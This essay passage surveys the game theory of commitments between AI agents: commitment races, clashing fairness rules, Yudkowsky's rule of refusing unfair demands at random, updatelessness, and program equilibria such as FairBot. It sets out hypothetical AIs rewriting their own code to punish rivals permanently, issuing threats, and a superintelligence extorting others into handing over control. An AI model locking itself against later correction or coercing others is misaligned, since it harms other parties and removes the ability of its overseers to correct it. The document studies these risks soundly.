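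Strangers may do much worse. Suppose two strangers each lose two extra points for every point they concede, and value a payoff one round later at 90% of the same payoff now. By Dutta's formulas, they may both demand the whole pie for six rounds before splitting it evenly, which destroys almost half its value. If they lose ten extra points for every point they concede, the delay can last 17 rounds and destroy five-sixths of the value. Two AI agents built by different companies and meeting for the first time look more like strangers. In Dutta's model, a failed round also releases both sides from their demands, whereas the AIs with locked successors get no second round.

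How long a commitment lasts matters in other models too. Miettinen and Perea let both sides set a minimum share at the start of every round, which binds them for that round only. They then take turns making offers, and they always agree at once. Suppose the pie is worth 100, and if the current round fails, the two will split it evenly in the next, when the delay will have reduced the value of each half to 45. Without commitments, the proposer would offer 45 and keep 55. With commitments, the responder sets a minimum of 55, and the proposer offers 55 because the remaining 45 is as much as it would get by waiting. The proposer gains nothing by setting its own minimum, since it sees the responder's before making an offer. Both sides know whose turn it is and what the other has committed to, so their commitments do not collide.

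Miettinen and Perea add that their result would not hold if the parties expected the commitments to bind in later rounds. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies commitments that last until they lapse at random. These lead to a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out and agreement comes late. *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* (Tatur) studies commitments that may well fail. As they become weaker, the results approach a version of the Nash bargaining solution that allows for unequal bargaining power. Together these models suggest that permanent commitments made blindly are dangerous, and that commitments with a short expiry date are much safer.

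People who could make incompatible commitments mostly avoided doing so in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), an experiment in which pairs divided €12. In one version, both people could make a binding commitment to a minimum share at the same time. The proposer then made an offer, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. A standard refinement of the theory predicted that proposers would not commit and that responders would claim €10. Instead, both sides committed to about half. In the late rounds, these pairs lost almost nothing to disagreement, while people playing an ordinary ultimatum game still lost a significant amount to rejected offers.

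This is evidence against the gloomier models, at least for people dividing a small sum of money. The participants could all see what an even split was, and they had several rounds of practice with different partners. Two AIs dividing territory, computing power and influence over a successor's values may not have an obvious halfway point. Chlaß and Miettinen also discuss a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which information about the proposer's commitment did not change how responders committed. People who ignore such information can avoid collisions only if their demands happen to be compatible.

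### The race to commit first

If the first to commit wins, each agent has a reason to hurry, even though hurrying makes collisions more likely. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about, so they don't hold a threat against whoever made it. Such an agent will threaten another whenever it expects the other to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite enough further threats to make resistance worthwhile. When two such agents meet, the first to commit can largely dictate what the other does.

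Each agent would prefer to think carefully before binding itself, because a hasty commitment may be a bad one. But careful thought includes predicting what other agents will do, and an agent that discovers a rival's commitment will adapt to it. If it learns that its rival has committed to demanding 60 out of 100, its best response is to take 40. If it had committed to 60 before finding out, it might have got 60, or nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what its rival has done.

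Kokotajlo compares the problem to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or to stop the game and take the larger share. Both do well if they pass many times. But each wants to stop just before the other does, and by that reasoning the first player should stop immediately. Similarly, agents as a group gain from learning about one another before they commit, but each gains from committing a little earlier than the rest.

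Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it bound itself, not on the clock. Suppose agent A publishes a commitment on Monday, and agent B, which has never heard of A, commits on Tuesday. A committed a day earlier but had no influence over B. Now suppose B instead reads A's code on Sunday and predicts what A will do on Monday. B may then give way to a commitment that A has not yet made, so being too good at predicting a rival can put an agent at a disadvantage.

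This makes it hard to escape the race by adopting a better decision rule. Some theorists favor "updateless" agents, which follow whatever plan they would have chosen before learning the facts of their situation. Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, and the Center on Long-Term Risk also treats it as a commitment. An agent still has to decide how much to learn about others before adopting the rule, so it again faces pressure to adopt it early.

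### A war over what is fair

Commitments can collide even when neither agent is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves so that they will resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

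The two rules can produce very different divisions. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units of computing capacity. A could use all of it, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 50 each, because that division maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, here two-thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their claims total 117, and each regards the other's claim as an attack it has committed to punish. If each had adopted the other's rule, their claims would have totaled only 83 and would not have conflicted.

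Better reasoning after the commitment does not help, since the commitment was meant to prevent later reasoning from weakening it. The AIs could have avoided the war by making some allowance for other reasonable views of fairness. But in a commitment race, an agent that stops to consider how others might define fairness risks losing to one that doesn't.

### Would capable agents really do this?

Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might not be rare among AIs. An AI might be able to make itself vengeful for life by changing its code, which people cannot simply decide to do. Others may also find an AI's commitments easier to believe, and some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. Reputation may restrain AIs less, because the threats can be so devastating and because an AI may not expect to meet many other powerful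 agents that would exploit a show of weakness. And people do fight terrible wars, especially where no authority governs them.

The claim that AI commitments will be easier to believe is the least certain of these, because large neural networks are so opaque. But the argument for collisions does not depend on it, because a commitment that nobody can verify will not make the other side yield, and if it is binding it can still cause a disaster.

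Another objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee the collision and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has done that thinking. The agent may become very wise later, but it will still be bound by its earlier choice. Even an AI wiser than people when it commits could make mistakes nobody has anticipated. The Center on Long-Term Risk shares this worry, and is unsure whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Its staff found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the approach the Center studies.

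Kokotajlo hopes that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments, and so be too incompetent to do much harm. But he would not rely on this.

An agent might also protect itself by refusing to observe its opponent's commitments. In Chicken, a blindfolded driver cannot see whether the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so throwing it out cannot pressure the blindfolded driver to swerve. This tactic has the same weakness as Schelling's unreachable negotiator, in that the driver must act on a guess about the opponent. If both drivers guess that the other will swerve, they crash.

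Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more thought, though he does not claim that disaster is the most likely result. He has since written that truly rational agents will probably handle these situations better than people do. As a precaution, an agent could keep learning about the world but put off studying what hostile agents might do. It could then become wiser before it knew enough about its rivals to be swayed by their commitments.

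The incentive to race also depends on how likely opponents are to resist. An agent that locks in 60 against opponents who would otherwise split evenly does worse if more than one in six of them refuses to yield. Kokotajlo expects many real agents to have some resistance to exploitation, whether from training or from their designers, which would make aggressive commitments a poor strategy. Such resistance would not prevent conflict between two agents that are both determined to resist exploitation but disagree about what counts as exploitation.

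### Why an exit clause may not help

Schelling warned that two sides whose commitments have collided may fail to undo them, even though both want to, because each way of undoing them leads to a different division and they have to bargain over which to use. Human negotiators often escape by reinterpreting what they said. If one side has vowed to accept nothing less than a "proportionate contribution", the other can help it find a meaning of "proportionate" that allows a deal without loss of face, but a program's demand for 60.0% can't be reinterpreted this way.

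An exit clause could resolve these collisions, but the Center on Long-Term Risk explains why AIs might not adopt one. With such a clause, each AI would demand 60% unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would withdraw its demand. If both AIs did this, the collision would end and they could split the resource evenly. However, an AI that can read the other's clause knows that a high demand will make the other withdraw, which gives it a reason to make one. It could commit to demanding 90% and leave the other only 10%. Foreseeing this, each AI may prefer a demand with no exit clause.

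Even if no one could demand more than 60, the exit clause would not remove the original problem. If both AIs have the clause, they get 50 each. If only one has it, that AI gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither has it, both get nothing. These are the same payoffs as for waiting and locking in, so the AIs are still playing Chicken, but now they are choosing whether to include the clause. If they choose without seeing each other's code, the random equilibrium again has both of them leaving it out 4% of the time.

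An exit clause is safe only if it does not reward the other side for demanding more. Safe Pareto improvements try to avoid this by leaving each side's demands unchanged and making conflict less harmful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He holds that commitment races arise only among agents that would respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed.

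## The case that a well-designed agent can refuse to be bullied

Yudkowsky expects capable agents to judge a demand by its terms, whether or not the other side has precommitted to it. An agent that locked in a greedy demand would then do no better than one that asked for a fair share, so it would have no reason to rush to commit.

Refusing every unfair offer would have this effect, but a responder who is offered $4 out of $10 and insists on $5 gets nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder loses less on average because it refuses only some of the time.

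### Refusing just often enough

Suppose the responder thinks an even split of the $10 is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. Larger demands succeed less often:

| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Bargains that fail | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
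|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (always accepted) | none | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | 17% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | 29% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | 38% | just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | 44% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

When a proposer demands $6, the responder refuses about one time in six, which costs it about $0.67 on average compared with always accepting the $4. A proposer who knows the rule has no reason to demand more than $5, and if all proposers know the rule and act on it, the responder never has to refuse.

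People already do something similar. Yudkowsky's reference page *Ultimatum game* reports that people in experiments almost always accept $5 out of $10, and that the further an offer falls below $5, the more likely they are to reject it.

The responder treats a demand for $6 the same way whether the proposer chose it a moment ago or programmed a machine to make it last year. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) would apply the rule even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. The responder refuses only often enough to make the demand unprofitable. Unlike the AIs in Kokotajlo's war over fairness, it isn't trying to hurt the proposer.

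Yudkowsky published an earlier version without the dice in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In that version, an agent can accept an unfair deal as long as the other side gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose an agent thinks a fair deal would give each side 12, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. It should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would reward the other side for being greedy. But it can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11, since both get less than 12.

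Both versions require the agent to know what a deal is worth to the other side and what that side could get elsewhere. If a proposer demands $6 but can collect $2 from somebody else when refused, an acceptance rate of 5/6 gives it $5.33 on average. To hold that average to $5, the responder would have to accept no more than three times in four. If an agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in at all.

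The refusal also has to be final. Suppose a proposer demands $9 and, if refused, offers an even split. It gets $9 five times in nine and $5 otherwise, so it averages $7.22 and the responder averages $2.78. Samin suggests rejecting every early offer and randomizing only on the last one. But a counterpart may return with a better offer for innocent reasons, such as losing another buyer, and the responder may be unable to tell this from a tactic.

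So a responder using this defence against commitments must also make a commitment. A person who has just rolled "refuse" can still accept the $4, which gives them a strong reason to roll again. Software can draw the number, refuse and close the negotiation automatically, but this deters only proposers who know that it will.

### When both sides are honest

The rule makes greed unprofitable, but it can't remove a sincere disagreement. Suppose the proposer believes it deserves $6 of the $10 because it did more of the work, while the responder believes in an even split. The proposer asks only for what it thinks is fair, but the bargain still fails one time in six. If the roles were reversed, the agent that believes in an even split would propose $5 each. The other agent, which believes it deserves $6, would reject that offer slightly more than one time in five.

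In general, the chance of agreement is slightly below the amount the responder thinks the proposer deserves, divided by the amount the proposer asks for. If each agent sincerely believes it deserves $6 of the $10, about 33% of their bargains fail. The failure rate rises to about 57% if each believes it deserves $7, and to about 75% if each believes it deserves $8.

This is still much better than war. In the dispute over 100 units of computing capacity, A claims about 67 and B thinks A should get 50. If B followed Yudkowsky's rule, it would accept A's claim almost 75% of the time.

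Failures caused by a bully should stop once it learns that its demands don't work, but honest agents have no such lesson to learn, because neither was trying to gain an advantage. Yudkowsky describes the rule in a story where children play bargaining games until they agree on what is fair, and fewer offers fail. When a reader asked whether agents in general should revise their idea of fairness after many rejections, Samin said they mostly shouldn't, and certainly not towards an uneven split between equals. An agent that revised its standard whenever others complained would be easy to exploit. Two AIs from different developers could therefore keep failing to agree in a sixth of their bargains indefinitely.

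A reply to the 2013 post proposed a less wasteful method, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If both agents believe they deserve $6, each gets $4 for certain and $2 is wasted, whereas the random rule wastes $3.33 on average. But an agent's view of what the other deserves has no effect on its own payoff, so nothing discourages it from being stingy or from using its control over the other's payoff as a threat. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making each step away from an agent's idea of fairness slightly worse for the other side as well.

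### When a failed bargain is a disaster

So far, a failed bargain has left both sides with nothing. If it also hurts the proposer, the responder can accept more often and still make the demand unprofitable. The required acceptance rate is just under (fair share + damage) / (demand + damage), where damage is what failure costs the proposer. For a demand of $6 out of $10, the results are:

| Failure costs the proposer | Failure costs the responder | Bargains that fail | Responder's average |
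|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 3.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.9% | 3.02 |
| 0 | 100 | 16.7% | −13.33 |

When failure hurts both sides equally, a tiny chance of disaster is enough to deter the proposer, so the responder's expected loss from resisting stays small even if the damage would be enormous. But if failure hurts only the responder, the responder still has to refuse one time in six, and each time it loses 100 when it could have got 4 by giving in. Resisting is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough later demands, or if most proposers know about the policy beforehand and never make the demand.

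Samin works through a game of Chicken in which both drivers lose 100 if they crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which Samin treats as the fair result. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the other should swerve about 97% of the time, which keeps the committed driver's average just below 2. The resisting driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved and 100 if it never did.

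A 3% chance of a crash is small for a single meeting, but if the same demand were made every time, a crash would be more likely than not by the 23rd meeting. A committed driver who understood the policy would give up long before that. A driver who sincerely believed it had the right of way might not, so random refusal protects least when the disagreement is honest and the outcome of conflict would be terrible.

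### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Once a threat is locked in, giving in is better for the agent than refusing, so it needs a reason to refuse. For Yudkowsky and others, that reason is updatelessness, which means keeping to the policy the agent would have chosen beforehand.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains updatelessness with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent can pay $100 and get nothing in return. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it gains nothing by paying, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

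The same reasoning applies to the earlier target that would lose 10 by complying with a threat and 50 by defying it. Suppose threateners can predict the target's policy and commit to threats only when they expect the target to comply. A target with a policy of complying will face threats and lose 10 each time, while one with a policy of refusing will face none. An updateless target refuses even if a threat arrives, because refusing was the better policy.

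Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how many threateners take the target's policy into account. Some may have committed to their threats without knowing anything about the target, and they will punish a refusal anyway. If they make up a fraction q of all potential threateners, a target that refuses loses 50q on average, and one that complies loses 10. Refusing is better only if q is below 20%, and an updateless agent has to estimate q from what it believed before it met this threatener.

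Soto argues that updatelessness therefore moves the race to the choice of starting beliefs. In the earlier game over a pie of 100, locking in a demand of 60 raises an AI's expected share if the other AI has less than a 20% chance of locking in too. If two updateless AIs both start out believing this chance is 10%, they will both lock in and get nothing. Each could have avoided this by responding to what it learned about the other, but an AI known to respond that way can be exploited.

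Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and still act as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the difficulty is deciding beforehand which actions should depend on which information. Making actions depend on more information helps an agent avoid crashes but gives others more control over it. The best balance depends on what other agents are like, and agents with different starting beliefs will choose differently.

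DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes a similar argument against relying on a policy of fair demands and proportionate refusals. Such a policy prevents conflict if almost everyone adopts it, or if the other side observes it and chooses the best reply. But an agent that refuses to adapt to its opponents' policies because it fears exploitation has little reason to expect them to adapt to its own.

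Samin and DiGiovanni were still debating this in 2026, in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Samin expected smart agents to solve the problem, arguing that it is irrational to threaten an agent that has the right policy. DiGiovanni answered that the threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected the target to have a different policy. The threat would then be a mistake that the threatener couldn't take back.

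DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be common, because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. This is a good reason to expect most AIs to be moderate. But an AI whose goals leave it with little to lose from conflict may still gamble on an aggressive demand, and a policy of refusal would not stop it.

An updateless agent also has to distinguish threats from plain facts. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, because boulders don't roll down hills to make drivers swerve. But if agents give way to boulders, a bully gains by looking like one. Samin's answer is that the agent should yield unless somebody made the boulder to influence drivers. Similarly, a tenant should pay the rent if the landlord would evict a non-payer simply to let the flat to someone else. In Schelling's terms, the landlord is giving a warning rather than making a threat.

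An agent can resist only the commitments meant to exploit it if it can tell which ones those are. When a company's purchasing agent has a fixed price limit, the supplier's agent may not know whether the company set it because of a tight budget or to squeeze suppliers. The supplier loses a worthwhile sale if its agent resists a limit that reflects a tight budget, but accepting a limit meant to squeeze suppliers rewards the company for setting it.

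### No general procedure yet

Yudkowsky's rule gives a clear answer for dividing $10, but not a method that an AI could apply to any negotiation. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 and reported little progress, and others seemed to be stuck at about the same place. Dai could not see how to generalize Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even informally, and thought there might not be a good solution. Agents may be able to do no better than race as cleverly as possible, or mix racing with trade and cooperation.

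Yudkowsky accepted part of this, saying he had described properties a solution should have but did not know how to derive one from first principles. The essay *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies the same acceptance rule to bargaining over votes, likewise relies on theorems that "seem like they ought to be proven someday".

Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to cope with bullying, but worries that developers may build agents that are not truly rational. Standard textbook theories recommend the best response to whatever the opponent does, which rewards opponents who commit early. An AI might follow these theories because its designers chose them, or because it picked them up early in training.

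There may be no simple algorithm that does well in a world of varied agents. Kokotajlo suspects that many ordinary people would outperform the best simple decision theory in such a world, so proposes looking at messier designs. One is an agent that pursues its goals in the usual way but has a separate rule against being exploited. A classifier trained to recognize exploitation checks each plan the agent considers and blocks any in which somebody would be taking advantage of the agent. The agent could refine the classifier's concept of exploitation through moral reasoning, as long as the classifier also checked that reasoning for attempts to talk the agent out of its defences.

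An opponent that could run a copy of the agent might search for a demand that the classifier fails to recognize. Kokotajlo suggests that the classifier could count any such search as exploitation, though this helps only if the agent knows that the opponent has a copy. The classifier might also block honest offers, which would again leave two decent agents unable to agree.

Others cannot exploit an agent that never gives in, but they can still hurt it. As Kokotajlo accepts, opponents may adopt equally rigid rules against accepting what the agent calls fair, also to avoid losing bargaining power. An agent that cares only about results may lose more from its defences than it gains if enough of the agents it meets are already committed to punishing resistance.

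Kokotajlo also suggests learning from history. In some cultures, people could swear oaths and lost much of their standing if they broke them, and many societies developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without encouraging bullies. AIs could study which of these worked, especially between people from different cultures.

Dai is less impressed by the human record, since people give in to empty threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. If that is right, some AIs may not need to be good at refusing threats, provided some authority can stop the threateners. Dai warned that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable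 than people, could take much more from its victims than human rulers can, for instance by demanding that they build an AI that serves it and hand over control.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) challenges the idea that agents have to hurry to commit. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) so far apart that they learn about each other only by simulating each other. Each agent has to choose its commitment before it examines the other's, and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for the other to simulate, but neither deadline is urgent.

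Each agent then commits to a share of the pie without seeing the other's commitment. Two claims of 49% are compatible, and backup commitments can divide what is left. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point more for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment increases the other until both sides have 47%, which is a modest loss.

The extra punishment is meant to deter gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope that the other had asked for only 30%. If it was wrong, it would lose nothing, because it would still get the 49% it could have had with a more modest claim.

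The argument assumes that both agents can think carefully about their commitments without accidentally imagining the other well enough to be influenced by it. It also assumes that they guess each other's claims accurately, so that any overlap is small. Finally, it assumes that no powerful agent can turn itself into a "rock", which makes a demand and cannot negotiate, and have others know this before they choose their own commitments.

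The author estimated a 75% chance that the solution works, but three days later described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any agent that became a rock before realizing the exception would exist. This spares it some fights and seems not to encourage new rocks, since it never rewards anyone for anticipating the exception. But if sensible agents all add it, blindly becoming a rock is a winning strategy, and the race may return.

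The author narrowed the claim to say that graded punishment can keep a small overlap from escalating. At the punishment rate in the example, each side's share falls by three points for every point above 50 that both claim. If both claim 55, each gets 35. If both claim 60, each gets 20, and if both claim two-thirds of the pie, neither gets anything. A gentler rate of a tenth of a point would leave each side with about 38 when both claim 60, but it would do less to discourage a gambler from claiming 70.

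## The case that readable commitments make cooperation possible

So far, agents have mostly used commitments to take a larger share or protect the one they have, but two agents can also use them to cooperate. In Myerson's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who pledges to be friendly if and only if the other is friendly gives the other a reason to be friendly too. But if both players make this pledge, each one's action depends on the other's, and the pledges alone do not settle whether they end up friendly or aggressive. If each side's software can read the other's, there are ways to write the pledges so that both cooperate.

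### Programs that play for their owners

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 points and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Neither cares about the other's town. In thousands of points, the payoffs are (A's first):

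| | B gives to global warming | B cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| A gives to global warming | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| A cleans its own streets | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund gains 10 by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does. Both therefore clean their streets and get 30 each, although they would each get 40 if both gave to fight global warming. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which giving to fight global warming is cooperating and cleaning the streets is defecting.

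Now suppose that each fund hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. In this program game, the funds choose programs instead of donations, and each program is a readable, conditional commitment. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither fund would gain by switching programs while the other kept its own. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004.

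Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, since neither fund can gain by replacing its own. Program games add equilibria in which both funds cooperate.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. If they are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When both funds submit this program, each gets 40. If one fund submits a different program, the other fund's program defects and the first fund gets at most 30, so neither gains by switching. Several theorists had found the same trick earlier, as far back as 1984.

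However, the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies that defect against each other because they differ only in a comment, which has no effect on what either program does. Two real funds would rarely submit identical code, because each would need some code specific to its own causes.

A fund could give its program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. They wanted a program that could work out for itself whether another was worth cooperating with.

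### Cooperating on proof

If two programs each begin by running the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem by using mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, reads the other program's code and searches for a proof that the program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate back.

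Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is not obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual defection would also be consistent with this rule, and neither proof seems able to start without the other. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate, using Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

The argument uses a statement about itself. Let L be the statement "If L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate."

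1. Suppose L has a proof. A proof can be checked mechanically, so there is also a proof that L has a proof. Together, these prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot's search finds that proof, so both do cooperate.
2. Step 1 has shown that if L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate. That is exactly what L states, so step 1 is itself a proof of L.
3. L therefore has a proof, and by step 1 both FairBots cooperate.

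FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other, as do some that use different proof systems. FairBot therefore avoids most of the fragility of the exact-copy program.

The result depends on what each program searches for. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The same argument, with the two actions swapped, shows that two of these programs defect against each other. Few designers would guess from reading the code that only the programs that defect by default end up cooperating with each other.

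Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this question with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since nobody can exploit the suspicious program, it must defect while the trusting one cooperates.

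FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so a fund using FairBot earns 40 when it could have earned 50 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and offer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

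Critch and colleagues limit the length of the proofs their programs can check. A limit of ten characters is too short to prove even that an unconditional defector will defect, while a billion characters, or roughly 200,000 pages, is more than enough. With a large enough limit, two FairBots still cooperate. Each program looks for proofs by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, though real proof-finding software takes shortcuts.

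No method can verify every possible program (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an early tournament that was also discouraging, a 2013 contest in which programs could read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

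### Running the other program

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to stop programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of stopping the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after 100 runs on average. The program one level up copies that cooperation, as does each one above it, so both programs cooperate every time.

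A fund that submits an unconditional defector against this program gets 50 one time in a hundred and 30 otherwise, an average of 30.2, when it would have got 40 by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting would be unprofitable even if the program cooperated unconditionally 49% of the time. A small chance is still better, because defectors benefit from unconditional cooperation. A 1% chance reduces the simulating fund's average payoff against a defector by only 0.1.

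Unlike FairBot, this program doesn't need a theorem prover. It only needs to be able to run the other side's code, which must be the same code that will make the real decision. Verifying that for a real AI agent is a separate problem, and may not be possible.

### Almost any split can be an equilibrium

Both funds getting 40 is one of many cooperative equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games. As Lin and colleagues summarize it, programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, possibly chosen at random, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did.

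In such an equilibrium, each program plays its part in a chosen outcome if the other program is the expected one. Otherwise, it holds the other player to the lowest payoff it can force. Since the chosen outcome gives each player at least that much, no player gains by submitting a different program.

In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem similar to Tennenholtz's for conditional commitments in general, including those made by people and institutions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes these commitments as devices that choose an action based on the other players' devices. Kalai and colleagues let the players randomize when they choose their devices, whereas Tennenholtz lets the programs randomize as they run.

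The theorem also reveals a problem for bargaining, because many different agreements are equilibria, including unequal ones. Each fund can guarantee itself 30 by cleaning its own streets. Suppose B's program always gives to global warming and A's does so only half the time, but each program cleans its own fund's streets if the other program isn't the one specified. A then gets 45 on average and B gets 30. This is an equilibrium even though B does no better than it would without an agreement, because B can't gain by submitting a different program. The mirror image, where B gets 45 and A gets 30, is also an equilibrium. So is every point on the line from each of these outcomes to the one where both get 40.

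In the demand game, the range of equilibrium outcomes is even wider. When players can claim any share of 100, a program can punish the other side by claiming everything, so neither player is guaranteed more than zero. Every division of the 100 is then a program equilibrium, and so are wasteful outcomes, such as each player getting only 10.

Suppose each owner in the demand game has to choose between two programs. The first claims its side of a 60–40 split in A's favor if it can prove that the other program will accept that split, and otherwise claims all 100. The second does the same with an even split. The owners' payoffs are (A's first):

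| | B submits the 60–40 program | B submits the even-split program |
|---|---|---|
| A submits the 60–40 program | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
| A submits the even-split program | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

A prefers the 60–40 split and B prefers the even one. If each submits its favorite program, each program correctly reads that the other will not accept its split, and both claim 100. Both owners get nothing, even though neither program deceived the other. There is also an equilibrium in which both owners choose their programs at random. The bargain then fails about half the time, and A and B average only about 27 and 22.

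An owner could avoid this by submitting a program that accepts either split, but such a program, like the exit clause, rewards the other side for insisting on more. The owners could instead have their programs renegotiate after a clash, which is one form of safe Pareto improvement.

Readable code helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both funds want to reach the same outcome and lack only assurance that the other will cooperate. It cannot give two owners who want different splits a reason to choose the same one. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, and that the resulting combination of strategies may be bad for both and not an equilibrium at all. They also report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection in both program games and ordinary repeated games.

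The outcomes a program can reach can also depend on how it reads the other program's code. Glass cites a 2025 result by Emery Cooper and colleagues that simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

### When one side has a secret

The funds know each other's values, and players in the demand game know what they are dividing. But negotiators often have private information, and a commitment to a fair deal is hard to write if neither side knows what the other could get without a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how private information can lead to war even when both countries would prefer a settlement.

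To put illustrative numbers on the example, suppose two countries are disputing territory worth 100. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 refuses it, they fight, which lowers each country's payoff by 10. Country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong, so its expected payoff from fighting is 20 if it is weak and 60 if it is strong. Country 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that country 2 is weak.

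If country 1 offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and country 1 keeps 80. A strong opponent fights, which leaves country 1 with 20. Country 1 therefore gets 74 on average. An offer of 60 would always prevent war, but country 1 would keep only 40, so it offers 20 and accepts a 10% risk of war.

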